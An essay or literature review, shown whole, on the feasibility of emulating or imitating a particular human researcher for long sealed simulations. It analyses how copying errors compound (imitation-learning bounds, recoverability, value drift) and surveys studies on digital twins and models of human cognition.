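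The usual reply is that minds work at a coarser level than molecules, so a learned replacement only has to match what the original part does. The critic granted that this has some force, but asked how anyone would capture, for example, the changes in gene activity that alter a cell's electrical behaviour over hours. A commenter suggested that the kind of error matters, because random noise in every neuron's firing might average out, whereas subtly wrong memories would do more damage. The critic expected whole processes to be missing or distorted, giving a copy that doesn't form new concepts or doesn't feel dread when it should.

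This claim is too strong if it covers every filler. A model that estimates a synapse's strength from its size adds very little that isn't human, and builders can test it on synapses that weren't in its training data. The argument is much stronger for fillers that replace processes nobody has measured, most of which are slow.

### Imitators trained on brain data

A mixed method can also start with a trained network and give it brain recordings to learn from. Gwern Branwen proposed this in *WBE and DRL* (2018), crediting the idea to an online commenter called starspawn0. Branwen called the choice between training a mind from scratch and copying a brain neuron by neuron a "false dichotomy". Even crude recordings might help. For example, a network learning to drive could also learn to predict where a human driver looks, so it would not have to discover which parts of the scene matter. Other researchers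 had already used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, to help networks classify music and images. Branwen was surprised that this worked at all, but suspected that more ordinary data would usually work better.

In the more ambitious version, many people look at the same images while a scanner records their brain activity, and a single network trains on each person's recordings in turn to capture the procedure that all their brains share. This is the wrong aim for a sealed simulation that needs a particular trusted person. But if the shared procedure included how people learn, it would supply the update rules, which the builders of an emulation most lack. Recordings of people looking at pictures for an hour would contain hardly any information about how they learn.

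Wyeth's plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* aims to imitate one particular person. It adds data from that person's brain and body to the usual recordings to make the person's next action easy to predict.

The brain data also create a new problem. Before she types a word, her brain has already chosen it and begun to send commands to her fingers. A network that sees this activity can read off the word without modelling any of the thinking behind it. It would have an excellent score and would be useless without a brain attached. Wyeth's answer is to make the brain data steadily more out of date as training goes on. If a(t) is her action at time t, x is what she has seen and done, b is the brain data and d is the delay, the network learns

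P(a(t) | x up to t, b up to t − d)

and the trainers gradually raise d. With no delay, the network can read the choice directly. With a delay of a few seconds, the choice often doesn't exist yet in the data, so the network has to take the earlier brain state and work out what the brain would do next. With a delay of an hour, it has to follow a whole train of thought. It starts with an easy problem and, Wyeth hopes, ends up as something like a running simulation of her.

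The longer the delay, the less the old data determine her next action, and the more training again favours a clever predictor over a plain simulation. Wyeth's plan therefore relies on the network learning to simulate her while the problem is easy and continuing to do so as it gets harder. He thought that mathematical work on how networks generalise might help justify this assumption, but was optimistic that the work need not be fully rigorous, because the builders should get several tries. Those tries would all have to come before the simulation was sealed.

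In a sealed run, the delay grows without limit. By year three hundred, the newest real brain data are three hundred years old. Training could in principle prepare the network for a delay of weeks by having it predict how the person had changed in the meantime, given everything she had read and done. This kind of practice could teach it her way of learning. But there are far fewer examples of long delays, since a year of continuous recording contains more than 31 million separate gaps of one second and only twelve of one month.

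The recordings would also miss much of the person. If she never recalls a particular childhood memory while being recorded, it will be missing from the network's training data, although a scan of her synapses might preserve it. Critics of training on brain data have added that human motives depend heavily on hunger, pain, hormones and regions deep in the brain, which are the hardest things to record. A network would have to guess at these, which is a problem for a safety argument that depends on her motives.

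A commenter on Wyeth's plan preferred to have an AI model the whole world, including the person, and then extract the person from that model. The AI could use everything it had learned about physics, psychology and neuroscience, and could keep its model of her up to date between recordings. But someone would have to identify which parts of the AI's model represented her, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Wyeth thought this approach was technically harder than imitation but might be necessary at some stage. A sealed simulation would also lose much of the benefit, because it could not keep observing her.

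### Distilled emulations

Even a complete and accurate emulation might be too slow or expensive to run for centuries. Its builders could then train a smaller network (the student) to reproduce what the emulation (the teacher) does. Machine-learning engineers call this distillation and often use it to make cheaper versions of large models.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers how well an emulation of a person could be distilled into a learned imitator. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could train a separate student for each region on all the signals entering and leaving it, and the training might be quick and fairly cheap. If they can use only the emulation's outward behaviour, each hour of running it yields far less information, and training costs correspondingly more. The memo guesses that the next few seconds of behaviour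 could be distilled for not much more than the cost of making the emulation, but expresses much less confidence about capturing how someone's memories and beliefs develop over months or years.

The difference comes partly from the number of examples. Engineers can cut one day of the emulation's activity into 8,640 ten-second examples for the student. To get a thousand examples of how the emulation changes over ten years, they have to run it for ten thousand subjective years. They could run many copies in parallel, but they can't split up a single ten-year run, because each year depends on the one before. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times as fast as a person, so each run would take at least two years. Training the student to predict a century of change would be pointless, because engineers would first have to run the full emulation for a hundred subjective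 years many times over, and those runs would already have given them the answers they wanted from the student.

A student trained only on short stretches also lacks the emulation's way of learning. The emulation stores what it learns in its synapses, but the student has far fewer parts, and in general none of them corresponds to a particular synapse. Even if neuroscientists knew exactly how synapses change, engineers couldn't apply that rule to the student. The student captures how the emulation responds with the connections it had during training, so the engineers have to leave the student fixed, distil it again as the full emulation learns, or invent a new learning rule for it.

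Frozen students might still be useful in large numbers if they passed notes to one another, as in Leake's scheme. The critic of emulation research guessed how long each copy would have to stay accurate for an organisation of copies to get the world past the danger from AI within five years. The critic thought two minutes was far too short, thirty minutes was probably too short, five or ten hours was barely plausible, and a month was probably enough. Making a copy that stayed accurate for six months seemed about as hard as making one that lasted almost indefinitely. If these guesses are right, copies would need to last much longer than distillation can most easily achieve.

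### Momentary responses and long-term change

A simple test applies to all these designs. Any simulated researcher does two things, which we can write as

action = f(present state, input)
next state = g(present state, experience)

Here the state includes whatever lasts, such as memories, skills and emotional habits. In an emulation, f is the forward dynamics and g is the update rules. The test is whether the learned part belongs to f or g.

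If the learned part belongs to f, most of its errors show up early, while the designers can still compare the copy with the original. If it belongs to g, the copy can match the original perfectly on the first day and for some time afterwards, so no short trial will reveal the fault. Lappalainen's fly model passes the test because its learned numbers are all in f, although it has no g. The copy that is human for 30 seconds fails it. In Wyeth's imitator, a single network supplies both f and g, so the builders can't identify a part they left in its human form and should treat the whole network as a learned g.

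The test isn't perfect, because g works on whatever f produces. Suppose a filler makes the copy slightly calmer than the original whenever something goes wrong. This looks harmless on any one day, but people learn caution from being frightened, so even a correct g would gradually make the copy a more reckless researcher. A learned part of f is therefore least safe where it supplies the fear, pleasure or sympathy that the brain learns from, and safest in something like hearing or finger movements.

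Builders who must learn g could write down a family of learning rules that they think contains the human one, then use the person's recorded behaviour to pick the member that fits. The simulation would then change as she does, provided that the family contained her rule and the recordings were long enough to identify it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes noted that even ambitious searches of this kind have covered only about 100 bits of choices, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code. At that scale, neuroscientists would have to supply nearly all of the rule before imitation could settle the rest.

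## How small copying errors grow over a long run

A century gives a simulated researcher a great many chances to do something the original would not have done. If she makes one decision per waking second and is awake for 16 hours a day, the count is

16 × 3,600 × 36,525 days ≈ 2.1 billion decisions

With an error rate of one in a million, she would make about 2,100 errors. The chance of making none in N decisions at an error rate of ε is (1 − ε)^N, so keeping the chance of any error to 1% would require a rate of about 5 in a trillion. The designers could not confirm such a rate by watching her, because they would need about 30,000 subjective years of observation without an error to be 95% confident that her rate was that low.

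Nobody should hold a copy to this standard. The original researchers also choose the wrong word, misremember a lemma or spend a week on a hopeless idea. If one of them could live the same morning twice, she would probably make different choices the second time, so a copying error has to mean a choice outside the range of what she might have done. Most such errors would still have no lasting effect.

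The dangerous errors are those that do lasting harm, such as erasing the group's only notes, altering her own mind for the worse or writing down the wrong final answer. If they make up a share f of all errors, the expected number in a run is Nεf. If f is one in a thousand, the century contains 2.1 of them on average, and the chance of at least one is about 88%. If f is one in a million, the chance is about 0.2%. The designers can lower f without improving the copy, for example by building a closed world that backs up every document. Christiano's terminal, which lets a person create or change minds from the first day, probably raises f.

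This arithmetic assumes that an error doesn't change the rate of later errors. That is doubtful for a learned imitation, because a mistake can lead to a situation the original was never in, where another mistake is more likely. Error that grows in this way is called compounding error, and engineers know the problem well from robots. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a robot with low error on recorded demonstrations may still fail when it runs if the demonstrations don't cover the situations it meets.

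### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of compounding error can grow with the square of the length of the run. The argument is short. Suppose a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 (as good as possible) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let εₜ be the probability that the imitator disagrees with the original at step t of the original's own run, and let ε be the average of these probabilities over all T steps. Now assume the worst, that after its first disagreement the imitator is lost for good and pays the full cost on every remaining step. A first disagreement at step t has a probability of at most εₜ and costs at most T − t + 1, so

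excess cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make the first error, and the other from the number of steps that error can ruin. For an error rate of 0.00001 and a run of 1,000 steps, the worst-case excess cost is 10.

The excess can never be more than T, since each step adds at most 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. The two are equal when Tε = 1. At an error rate of one in a million, that happens after a million decisions, or about 17 days. Beyond that point the bound is simply the maximum possible excess, so it provides no assurance about a run lasting a century.

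The bound is exact when all the errors come at the start and nothing can undo them. An average error rate of 0.00001 over 1,000 steps could consist of a 1% chance of a wrong first choice and no errors afterwards. If the wrong first choice ruins all 1,000 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is 10. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example that reaches this bound. Errors spread evenly over the run do about half as much damage, because on average half the run is already over when they occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of this from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. After one wrong prediction, the program stays wrong until a second error corrects it. With the same error rate and run length, it makes about 5 wrong predictions on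 average.

This matters for any design in which one person starts alone and builds a world. A critic of Christiano's proposal worried that the first decisions would shape all the later ones, and the quadratic bound is tightest for those first decisions.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case. If the world has S possible situations and the learner has n recorded runs, there is some problem on which it loses at least an amount proportional to S·T²/n, even if it can question the original during training. The proof relies on situations the learner has never seen, where it can only guess. On Ross and Bagnell's example, however, behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single recorded run. Their example shows how much an imitator with a given error rate might lose, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an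 imitator.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a learner does better if it knows how every action changes the world. If the original is deterministic, such a learner's loss grows with T^1.5 at most, instead of T². This is mildly encouraging for a sealed simulation, because its designers write the rules of the inner world and know them exactly. But each researcher's world also contains the other researchers, and the designers can't write down how the others will react.

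### Recoverable errors

Drivers drift toward the kerb all the time and steer back within a second or two. Recoverability is the degree to which later good choices can undo the effect of a bad one, and it changes the mathematics a great deal. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. They then prove that

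excess cost ≤ uTε

The proof compares a series of mixed runs. In the first, the copy acts at every step. In the second, the original takes over for the last step, in the third for the last two, and so on until the original acts throughout. Neighbouring runs differ in who acts at only one step, and the original acts in both after that, so their costs differ by at most u times the probability that the copy and the original disagree at that step. Adding up the T differences gives the bound.

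If a wrong choice loses one step and the original can then carry on as before, u is 1. With an error rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, the excess cost is then at most 0.01, compared with 10 in the worst case. If a wrong choice can ruin the whole run, u is T, and the bound is T²ε again.

The comparison is slightly unfair because ε means something different in each bound. In the quadratic bound, it is the error rate in situations the original researcher gets into, and the designers can estimate it from recordings. In the recoverable bound, it is the error rate in situations the copy gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. An imitator might have an error rate of 0.00001 on a researcher's ordinary working days and a far higher one after it has quarrelled with all its colleagues. To measure ε for the recoverable bound, the designers would have to run the copy and ask the original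 what she would have done in the same situations.

Recovery can also be slow. Suppose the researcher accepts a false lemma and loses a month before someone notices. A month is about 1.75 million waking seconds, so u is 1.75 million even though the error was recoverable. If each of the century's 2,100 errors wasted a month, they would use up 175 years, so most must waste far less time than that if the researcher is to get any work done.

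The definition of u fits some errors badly because it assumes that the original takes over, whereas in a sealed run the copy has to recover by herself. She will want to find a false lemma, but if an error has made her care less about the people outside, she may not want to undo it, or even see anything to undo. The original would reverse the change the same afternoon, so u is small. But the copy will keep disagreeing with the original, and her error rate on questions about those people could rise from one in a million to nearly one. The bound would still hold, but with ε that large it would guarantee nothing useful.

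### Training on complete runs

The bounds above take the error rate per step as given. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra instead studied how much performance an imitator loses when it is trained on a given number of recorded runs. They found that, for behaviour cloning with log loss, this amount can be independent of the run's length.

The reason is easiest to see when the original is deterministic. Suppose there are M candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and the trainers have n complete recordings of the original. Take any candidate that would depart from the original somewhere in more than a share ρ of complete runs. The chance that it matches all n recordings anyway is less than (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). The chance that any of the bad candidates matches them all is therefore less than M·e^(−ρn). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate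 that fits the recordings satisfies

ρ ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n

If the total payoff of a run can vary by at most R, the expected loss is at most Rρ, a bound that does not include T.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which assumes a fixed error rate per step, so a longer run contains more errors. Here the trainers fix the number of recordings instead. Longer recordings contain more decisions, which expose more of the wrong candidates, so the error rate per step falls about as fast as the number of steps rises. When the original acts partly at random, the loss shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate, but it still need not depend on T. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments, the imitators' loss did not grow with the length of the task, and on Atari games it fell slightly.

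The result needs four conditions, and a sealed simulation meets some of them much better than others.

The total payoff has to be bounded, which the designers can easily arrange by scoring only the final answer, from 0 to 1. If they scored every step this way instead, R would equal T and the loss would grow in proportion to the length of the run. A score of 0 may mean human extinction, in which case even a 1% chance of going wrong is hard to accept.

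The model also has to use the same parameters at every step. If it had to learn a separate rule for each day, ln M would grow with the number of days and the dependence on length would return. A model of a person probably meets this condition as long as the rules by which she learns stay the same, although ageing would complicate this.

It is much less certain that the set of candidates contains the original. If Byrnes is right that a transformer with fixed weights can't reproduce years of human learning, then no setting of those weights reproduces the researcher, and more data will only help find the best available substitute. Researchers call this problem misspecification, and an emulation that leaves out a slow process in the brain has it too. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies training in which the learner acts and sees where its own mistakes lead, which can teach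 it to recover from them.

Only the condition about complete recordings clearly fails. No such recordings exist, because nobody has spent a century in a sealed simulation. Even for Byrnes's 100 bits of choices (M = 2^100), with δ = 1% and ρ = 1%, the formula implies that the trainers would need about 7,400 complete recordings, each a century long. With 1,000 bits, which is still tiny for a description of a person, they would need about 70,000. These numbers are enough to guarantee success, but a real imitator might manage with fewer.

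Leake's one-day intervals avoid part of the problem, because people can record whole days. If the copy goes wrong on one day in a million, the chance that it goes wrong at least once in a hundred years (36,525 days) is only about 3.6%. This assumes that every day resembles the recorded ones, which is doubtful once the notes contain eighty years of unfamiliar philosophy. By the same formula, guaranteeing a one-in-a-million error rate would take 74 million recorded days, even with only 100 bits of choices.

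The guarantee also depends on the quality of the data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) covers experts whose feedback is noisy, and one of its guarantees includes a term proportional to T·ln M/n, so the length of the run matters again. An extra condition and a different procedure can remove that dependence, but the bound then grows with M instead of ln M, and for 100 bits M is about 10³⁰.

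### Runs longer than the recordings

No recordings cover the full length of a sealed simulation, so an imitator has to be trained on short ones and then run far beyond them. Robotics has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Because collecting many full-length demonstrations of a very long task isn't feasible, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) includes tests on short segments that start at various points along existing recordings. An imitator meant to run for two hundred years can't be trained on segments from the later years, because no recordings of them exist.

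When training covers only the first h steps of a run, several models may do equally well on those steps but quite differently later. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, define temporal supervision bias as the difference in error over the full run between the worst of these models and the best model available. The bias is zero when h covers the whole run. The theory puts no useful limit on the bias for a century-long run with only a few months of recordings.

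Researchers tested this with AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands at a computer terminal. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a stronger model's transcripts, cut off at about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Agents trained on the shortest transcripts tended to stop too early. They succeeded in 78 attempts on average, against 111 for those trained on 12,000-token transcripts and 110 for those trained on 16,000-token transcripts. Successes in which the agent first failed and then recovered rose from 61 with the shortest transcripts to 83 with the longest. Recovery mostly happens late in a task, so short transcripts contain few examples of it. But agents trained on the longest transcripts also took more steps to succeed, 12.7 on average against 10.8 for the 12,000-token agents, and seemed to continue when they should have finished.

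Models trained by reward stop early in a similar way. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) explains that training rewards only chains of reasoning that end within the training length, so the model learns to finish near that length even when it has more time. If it continues, it is working in conditions it never trained in. The paper proposes changing how the model generates text so that even long reasoning stays close to the conditions it trained in. Leake's repeated mornings follow much the same idea.

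Some imitators run successfully for longer than they did in training. The robot controller in *SeedPolicy* (2026) trained with at most 120 frames of accumulated context and completed tasks about 640 frames long. *WorldToken* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which a robot swaps objects in a fixed order. The demonstrations contained at most five swaps, but the researchers let the controller continue indefinitely. In five of nine runs, it kept the right order even after the start of the run had dropped out of its memory. The best run made 31 correct swaps over more than 14 minutes.

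The robot managed this because the order repeats every three swaps, so the thirtieth swap was much like the third. Parts of a researcher's life repeat too, such as sleeping, checking proofs and settling small disputes, and a copy might keep those up for centuries. But the designers want the simulation for work that nobody has done before, and the copy would have no learned cycle to repeat for that.

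### Exponential growth with continuous actions

An imitator that writes text chooses from a finite list, so it can often make exactly the same choice as the original. Voltages, synaptic strengths and hand movements vary continuously, and a model never gets them exactly right. The result of Foster, Block and Misra doesn't carry over to this case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors can instead grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the task looks harmless. Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

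- The state of the world and the actions are lists of real numbers. The next state is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state and action, and the learner doesn't know that function.
- The world is stable. The effect of any small disturbance dies away exponentially, both with and without the expert's corrections.
- The expert is smooth and deterministic and acts on the current state alone.
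- The learner has a limited number of complete, noise-free recordings of the expert and no further contact with the expert or the world.
- The imitator is "simple". It acts on the current state alone, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness around that average is the same in every state.

Under these assumptions, there are families of problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's own runs as small as some η, which shrinks as recordings are added. Yet for every method that produces a simple imitator, at least one problem in the family leads to an error, when the imitator runs, of at least a constant times

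min(1.05^T · η, c)

where c depends on how smooth the imitator is. At 5% growth per step, an error grows a millionfold in about 283 steps.

A version with a single number x, which should stay near zero, shows how this can happen. Let

x(t+1) = ξρ·x(t) + u(t)

where ρ is greater than 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1, but the recordings don't reveal which. The imitator has to choose a correction u. If it uses u = kx, the error is multiplied at each step by k + ρ in one possible world and by k − ρ in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of ρ or more, so the error grows. In this version the world is unstable by itself. The actual proof uses worlds that would settle down if left alone, and the imitator's mistaken corrections make them unstable.

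Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction. As they trained an ordinary imitator, its error on unseen recordings of the expert fell, but its error when it controlled the system rose. A controller that produced random noise did better over time than every imitator they trained, because the noise didn't feed errors back into the system.

If the world can be unstable without the expert, the error can double at every step. No method that learns only from the recordings avoids this, even if its imitator perfectly remembers everything that has happened. The proof requires the state's number of dimensions to grow with the logarithm of the run's length. About 178 dimensions would be enough for 2.1 billion steps, and a brain has vastly more.

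These theorems show that small copying errors can grow badly in some problems, but not that imitating a person is one of them. They don't cover an imitator that writes text, and the main theorem doesn't cover one that remembers its past. An emulation is a closer match in one respect, because its builders may have to fit unknown synaptic strengths to limited recordings of continuous activity. The main theorem assumes a stable world and shows that errors can still grow if the model's own corrections are slightly wrong. So the processes that damp disturbances in a brain, such as the scaling down of synapses that have grown too strong, don't guarantee that an emulation's errors will stay small.

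The error need not grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning works, with error growing only about in proportion to T, if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that roboticists already use. The first is to have the imitator plan several actions and carry them out without looking at the state in between, which prevents exponential growth in error if the world is stable by itself. The second is to disturb the expert's actions during recording, so that the data show how the expert gets back on course. This second remedy works even when the world is unstable without the expert.

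The designers of a sealed simulation could borrow the second remedy. They might plant a false lemma in a researcher's notes, or have a colleague behave badly toward her for a week, and record how she recovers. This would teach an imitator to recover from ordinary trouble, but the designers can't arrange the disturbances that would arise in a third century of isolation.

### Random error and constant bias

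All these results depend on whether a gap between the copy and the original tends to shrink or to grow. The simplest model of this is the recursion

d(t+1) = a·d(t) + e

Here d is the size of the gap, e is the new error added at each step, and a is the share of the old gap that carries over to the next step. If the copy starts with no gap, the gap after t steps is

d(t) = e·(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a)

or simply e·t when a = 1. Take e = 0.0001. With a = 0.999, the gap levels off at 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1 and stays there forever. With a = 1.001, it reaches about 2,190 after 10,000 steps. If a step is one day, that is 27 years. A difference of 0.002 in a, far too small to notice in any short trial, separates a copy that stays close to its original for centuries from one that is lost within a decade or so.

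Like the bounds above, this is only a model of a mind. Nobody has measured *a* for a person, and a single number may not be able to describe how a person changes. The straight-line recursion would also stop making sense long before the gap reached 2,000, since there is a limit to how different two people can be.

Whether a is above or below 1 depends on what d measures. If one of two perfect copies of a researcher slept slightly worse on the first night, the two would soon be having different conversations and working on different problems. When d measures differences in their exact thoughts, a is almost certainly greater than 1, which is harmless. The safety argument requires a to be below 1 for the traits it relies on, such as honesty, judgement and concern for other people. Old habits, good books and colleagues who object to bad behaviour may all help a person return toward her original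 character, but it is unknown whether they would do so for three hundred years.

The nature of e matters as well. If the errors are random and as likely to go one way as the other, they partly cancel. If they always go the same way, they add up. After 10,000 steps, the gaps are as follows:

| a | Constant error of 0.0001 per step | Random errors with a typical size of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1 | About 0.002 |
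| 1 | 1 | About 0.01 |
| 1.001 | About 2,190 | About 49 |

When a is 1, a constant error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a random error grows in proportion to the square root of that number, so after 10,000 steps the constant error has grown a hundred times as much. When a is above 1, random errors also ruin the simulation, only somewhat later than constant ones.

Noise in an emulated neuron's firing and chance in an imitator's choice of words probably both cause random errors. A wrong update rule causes a constant bias, because it affects everything the researcher learns. Suppose the rule makes her 1% less troubled by other people's distress each year, and nothing in her surroundings corrects this. After ten years she would still have 90% of her concern, and her colleagues might attribute the loss to age. She would have 37% left after a century and about 5% after three centuries.

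Averaging a hundred copies would cut independent random errors to about a tenth, but it would not reduce this bias if all the copies learn by the same wrong rule. The researchers would also struggle to notice the change, because each could compare herself only with colleagues changing in the same direction at the same speed.

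## What has been measured: imitating individuals and running models for a long time

Nobody has copied a particular researcher and left the copy to work alone for a month, much less a century. Social scientists have measured how well a language model can answer a questionnaire as a particular person would. AI researchers have measured how models change over long conversations and how they perform over weeks of work, but those models weren't copies of anyone.

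### Answering a survey as someone else

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and asked it to answer other questions as that person. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again. People don't always repeat their earlier answers, so it is fairer to judge the model against each person's own consistency than to expect it to match every answer.

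The 2024 version of the study reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Source of the answer | Agreement with the person's first answer |
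|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A ratio like 85% is easy to misread because always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the person, already achieves 75% of people's own consistency. Together, the interview and surveys close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency on the retest. Demographic facts alone provide hardly any of this gain.

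The extra information didn't help with the economic games, which matter more to the safety argument. In one of them, the dictator game, a participant divides money with a person who has no say, which is a very small version of having power over someone. Across the five games, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own retest. The simulated participants also stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which compares several such studies, reports the same pattern for an earlier version of the simulations. They reached 86% of people's own consistency on the social survey but only 66% on the games.

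A larger test gave more discouraging results. The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. A language model with one person's answers in its prompt served as that person's "digital twin". On questions held back from the same survey, the twins predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people repeated their own answers when asked again. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

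Peng and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the real person's answer, from 0 for opposite ends of the scale to 1 for identical answers. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person averaged 0.746, a model given no information about them averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. Giving the twins each person's nearly 500 other answers therefore added almost nothing to this score.

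They helped more with telling people apart. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the twins rank the two people correctly. Correlation across people measures this, and it averaged 0.20 for the twins, 0.15 for the demographic model and 0.08 for the model with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Other models and settings, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached at most 0.23, although today's models are stronger and might do better.

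The two studies' results probably differ partly because their questions did. The social survey has many questions about religion and politics, and a person's answers to some of these predict many of her answers to the others. Peng and colleagues often used previously unpublished situations. Their twins reproduced a well-known psychological effect in the classic version of an experiment but not in a new version, which suggests that the model remembered the published result. A sealed simulation would consist mostly of new situations.

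The twins' errors also followed a pattern. Their answers were closer on average to the answers of the model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they were copying (0.252). Their answers included knowledge that these people lacked, and seemed more socially desirable. Because of this last error, designers of a sealed simulation could easily mistake a copy's kindness for a sign that they had copied a kind person well.

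Predicting a group is much easier than predicting an individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time on a set of opinion-survey questions, where predicting no difference would have scored 50%. But a model can get a group's average exactly right while giving every member the same answer. Even the averages aren't always accurate. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer was about as accurate as a poll of ten people. Group-level accuracy might be enough for market research, but the designers of a sealed simulation would choose a researcher because she is wiser or more honest than average, and a model that pulls her towards the average removes the reason for choosing her.

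### Predicting choices and making them

Survey answers are mostly separate choices, whereas a simulated researcher makes each choice in a situation that her earlier choices helped create. Psychologists have tested this difference with Centaur, a model of human decision-making. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) built it by training the open language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Centaur models people in general but adjusts its predictions to the choices a person has already made in an experiment.

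For people who weren't in its training data, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, while the others gave it 56 or 57%. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own choices instead of a real person's record, and found its behaviour human-like. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8.

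In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on three tasks and found large differences. In the simplest task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. People usually notice and switch after several rounds. A trivial model that predicts "the same as last time" is right in most rounds, but if it plays by itself it may never switch. Centaur had a milder form of this fault. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but played less naturally by itself. It adapted less reliably, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end.

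The comparison data for that task came from a standard learning model instead of real people, which weakens the result somewhat. But Centaur also behaved differently from people on the other two tasks. One was the two-machine task that Binz and colleagues had used to compare total earnings and the amount of exploration. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how the share of good choices changed from round to round, and found that Centaur's did not improve as people's did. Both results can be true, because a model can match people's average over a whole run without changing from round to round as they do.

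One possible explanation, from *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, is that much of the model's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to press J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted J, but Centaur continued to predict people's actual choices. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, although it did worse than with the correct instructions. Centaur seems to rely heavily on the record of real choices, which a sealed simulation wouldn't provide.

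Centaur's simulations can still be useful. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used them to find theories that also held for real people. But the task resembled Centaur's training data, and the choices were independent of each other, so errors could not build up.

### Imitating a researcher's judgement

None of these experiments involved research. The closest test of whether a model can imitate a particular scientist comes from *MirrorMind* (2025), a system that builds a profile of a scientist from 30 to 60 of their papers. For each of 200 scientists, its designers showed a model summaries of ten papers and asked which one the scientist wrote next. Two small language models chose correctly 49% and 52% of the time with the profile, and 37% and 42% without it. A random choice would be right 10% of the time. A scientist's next topic often follows from the last one, so a model can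 do well on this test without being able to predict how the scientist would judge an argument.

Other studies have measured research judgement in general, rather than how well a model imitates a particular person. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' proposals with the work that research communities later published. The agents often chose the same directions as the human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches, and where they differed, the agents' proposals tended to be weaker. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and predicted the results. Their predictions were better than a simple base rate. On average, a team of simulated researchers proposed no better experiments than a single one did, which is weak evidence against the idea that more copies would make up for poor judgement. The same paper cites an assessment by METR,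 an AI evaluation organisation, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set its research agenda.

No published study appears to test whether a model can imitate one researcher's judgement over weeks of work. Such a study would also be hard to score. Survey researchers can ask a person the same question twice to see how consistent the answers are, but someone who has spent three weeks on a problem can't start it again as if for the first time.

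### Drift in long conversations

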